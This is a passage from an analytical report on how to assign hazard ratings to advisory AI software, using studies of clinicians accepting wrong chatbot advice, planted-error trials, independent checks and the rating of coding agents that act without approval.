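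How much a later check helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the earlier one. If two reviewers each accept 35% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, about 12% get past both. If both accept the same wrong answers, 35% still get through. This overlap is likely when both read the same persuasive explanation or misleading citation. A second reviewer also adds nothing if they don't look at the evidence, as when the second lawyer in *Mata* signed without checking it.

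### The case for higher ratings

If a scheme lowers the rating of advisory software because a person will catch its errors, the reduction should match how many errors the person catches. The dermatology study, one of the few that allow a direct calculation, suggests that the reduction should be small. The Lahore trial also suggests a small reduction, although part of its 14-point loss may have come from not having correct advice.

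The doctors' review was also least reliable when the chatbot's advice seemed well supported, which was the case for nearly half of its errors in the dermatology study. Three doctors rated the citations for each of 192 questions. For 80.2% of the questions, at least two of the doctors thought that one or more citations supported the chatbot's answer. The chatbot was right on 92.9% of those questions and 65.8% of the others. These percentages imply that it gave 24 wrong answers, 11 of which seemed supported.

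Telling doctors to distrust citations would be a poor solution. In those figures, answers with supportive citations were more likely to be right, so a doctor who ignored the citations would lose useful information.

A low rating can also weaken two safeguards at once. The manufacturer does less analysis because it expects the user to catch mistakes, and the user checks less because a company or hospital has approved the product. If both do less, some errors will get past them.

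### The case against higher ratings

Advice can prevent more errors than it causes. The doctors in the dermatology study gave 40% fewer wrong answers after seeing the chatbot's advice. Of the 46 doctors, 37 became more accurate, eight stayed the same and one became less accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question. Still, an assessor who counts only the 17 right answers that doctors gave up for wrong advice would miss the larger number of wrong answers they corrected.

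People also make mistakes without advice. The medical students in the prescribing study missed 49.1% of harmful drugs when they had no alerts. A rating scheme that attributes every user error to the software would overstate the risk of advisory systems.

Acceptance rates from experiments may not apply to ordinary work. A doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful, and can order another test or ask a colleague. In the Kenyan clinics, health workers ignored much of the good advice they received, so they may have ignored bad advice too. Reviewers linked no death or hospital admission to the tool, though the trial could have missed rare harms.

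But the experiments could also understate overreliance. The dermatologists had to answer first and judge every citation, which many doctors would not do at work. The experiments could err in either direction, which is a reason to measure how often people accept advice in practice rather than assume that they check it well.

Higher ratings also cost money. A small company might abandon a useful tool if it had to meet the same requirements as the maker of an autonomous device, and patients would lose the benefit. The extra code analysis may also find little. Engineers can read a conventional program's code to see how it will behave, but a language model's behaviour depends mostly on what it learned in training. Requiring more code analysis would therefore help less than requiring more tests of the model and of the people who use it.

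### Why a hazard rating and a net benefit are different

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing a hazard rating with a judgement of net benefit. A hazard rating depends on what could happen if the software is wrong, and therefore determines how hard its developers should look for faults. Net benefit depends on whether people do better with the software than without it.

For example, an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, needs thorough testing because a wrong dose can kill someone. Hospitals use pumps because patients do better with them, but that benefit does not make a wrong dose less dangerous or justify lighter testing.

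The same is true of the dermatology chatbot. The 110 wrong answers that doctors corrected are evidence for using it, and the 17 right answers they gave up are evidence of a hazard that its developers should try to reduce. A hazard rating should not simply subtract the second number from the first, because the benefits and harms fall on different patients.

The two judgements can still affect each other. If a higher rating delays a useful system by a year, the people it would have helped go without it for that year. Regulators should weigh that loss against the errors that the extra work is likely to find. The loss would be a better reason for a lighter requirement than the assumption that users will catch the errors.

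### Four ways to rate advisory software

Regulators could rate a system by how often people accept its wrong advice, which would replace an assumption with a measurement. Chanda and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers report results separately for cases where the system is wrong. They cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

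How often people accept wrong answers would be a poor basis for a rating on its own, however. Suppose one system is wrong 2% of the time and people accept 65% of its wrong answers, while another is wrong 10% of the time and people accept 20%. People would accept 13 wrong answers per 1,000 from the first system and 20 from the second, even though they reject a larger share of the second system's errors. A useful rating would need both the error rate and the rate at which people accept errors. It should also include how often people accept right answers, because otherwise a manufacturer could improve its rating by adding warnings that make people reject everything.

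Measuring acceptance from a system's natural errors also takes a large study. To estimate a rate of about 35% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need roughly 87 cases in which the user was right at first and the system was wrong:

1.96² × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.10² = 87

The dermatology study produced 48 such cases from 736 decisions. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,330 decisions, or 84 doctors answering 16 questions each. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, they would need about 16,700 decisions. Better systems are therefore harder to study this way, and people may also be checking them less.

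Planted-error tests would avoid this difficulty because researchers choose how many errors to include. A regulator could require a manufacturer to test its product on people like its intended users, with one group receiving flawed advice, one receiving correct advice and one working alone. The last group, which the Lahore trials lacked, would show how many mistakes people make without advice.

The result would depend on the errors chosen. A manufacturer could plant obvious ones and report that its users caught nearly all of them. A regulator could reduce this risk by using the system's past mistakes, or by having someone other than the manufacturer choose the errors. People who know they are in a test may also check more carefully than usual, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

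Another option is to require a check that does not depend on the person's judgement of the advice. A program could look up every case cited in a brief before a lawyer files it, or compare a prescription with the patient's recorded allergies. If the citation check caught 95% of invented citations, it would reduce them 20-fold, far more than the dermatologists' review reduced the chatbot's errors.

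The word "independent" has two meanings here. The FDA uses it for a professional who reviews the basis of a recommendation and reaches their own judgement, even if the software supplied the material. In the military standard, independent mechanisms are separate safeguards that still work when the software fails. A misleading citation can lead a reviewing doctor to the wrong judgement, but it would not affect a separate check of the patient's allergies.

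Separate checks work best when there is a record to compare with the advice. They are much weaker for a diagnosis, a misdescribed court decision or an unfamiliar security flaw, where someone has to interpret the evidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that might help here, such as a warning when the search found only weak evidence, or a label showing whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. But if the same model wrote both the answer and the label, it could make the same mistake in both.

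The simplest option is to rate by severity alone and ignore the person's role. Under the military standard, every system that could contribute to a death would then have an index of 1. Nobody would have to guess how carefully people check, and manufacturers could not lower a rating by describing a product as advisory. But the rating would ignore the errors that people catch. The dermatologists reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the chatbot was wrong, and an autonomous system would have had no one to do that. Rating by severity alone would also put a tool that suggests textbook chapters in the same class as one that controls a drug pump, if a mistake by either could be fatal.

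The evidence best supports basing the initial rating on the severity of the harm an error could cause, and lowering it only for safeguards that someone has tested. Without a test, an assessor should assume that the user's review stops few errors. A manufacturer could get a lower rating by running a planted-error trial that shows otherwise, or by adding a separate check. This approach would cost more than the current schemes, so it makes most sense where an error could cause death or serious injury.

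### Agents that write and commit code

Coding agents are hard to rate because they both advise and act. An agent that proposes a change and waits for approval is advisory, but one that runs commands, edits files and commits code may change something before anyone reviews it.

For actions that take effect without approval, the acceptance rate is in effect 100%. If an agent deletes the wrong files, the developer has no chance to reject the mistake, and the calculation becomes:

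Probability of harm = probability that the action is wrong × probability that no other safeguard prevents or reverses it

The IMDRF term "supervised" describes such an agent better than "advisory", because a person can watch and intervene but does not have to approve each step. Under the military standard, an agent connected to hazardous equipment could move from category 4 to category 2, or to category 1 if nobody could stop it in time.

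Liu and colleagues recognise this change by dividing coding assistants into four types. They expect a tool that only suggests code to be in the lowest tier, and one that edits files with approval to be in the middle tier. They place an agent that works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals in the middle or highest tier, and one with access to a company's live systems in the highest. Their worked example departs from this scheme by placing the tool that only suggests code in the middle tier. Separating the types is still useful, because the same product can belong to any of them depending on its settings.

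Approval can also become a formality. In the SWE-chat records, agents often wrote nearly all the code that developers committed. A developer who approves hundreds of lines at once may have read very few of them. If an assessor rates the agent as advisory because a person approved the commit, the rating may rely on a review that never happened.

Once approved, code runs without the assistant or the developer. A developer may accept a function in a few seconds and install it in a system that makes thousands of payments a day without human involvement. Any mistake in the function then becomes part of an autonomous system, even though the assistant only gave advice. A risk rating of the assistant therefore cannot replace a rating of the software it helps to write.

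A rating should also apply to each configuration of an agent, not just to the product. A developer who turns off approval prompts to save time removes the human check without changing the model. Liu and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, tools or setting change, and by that rule turning off the prompts should trigger one.
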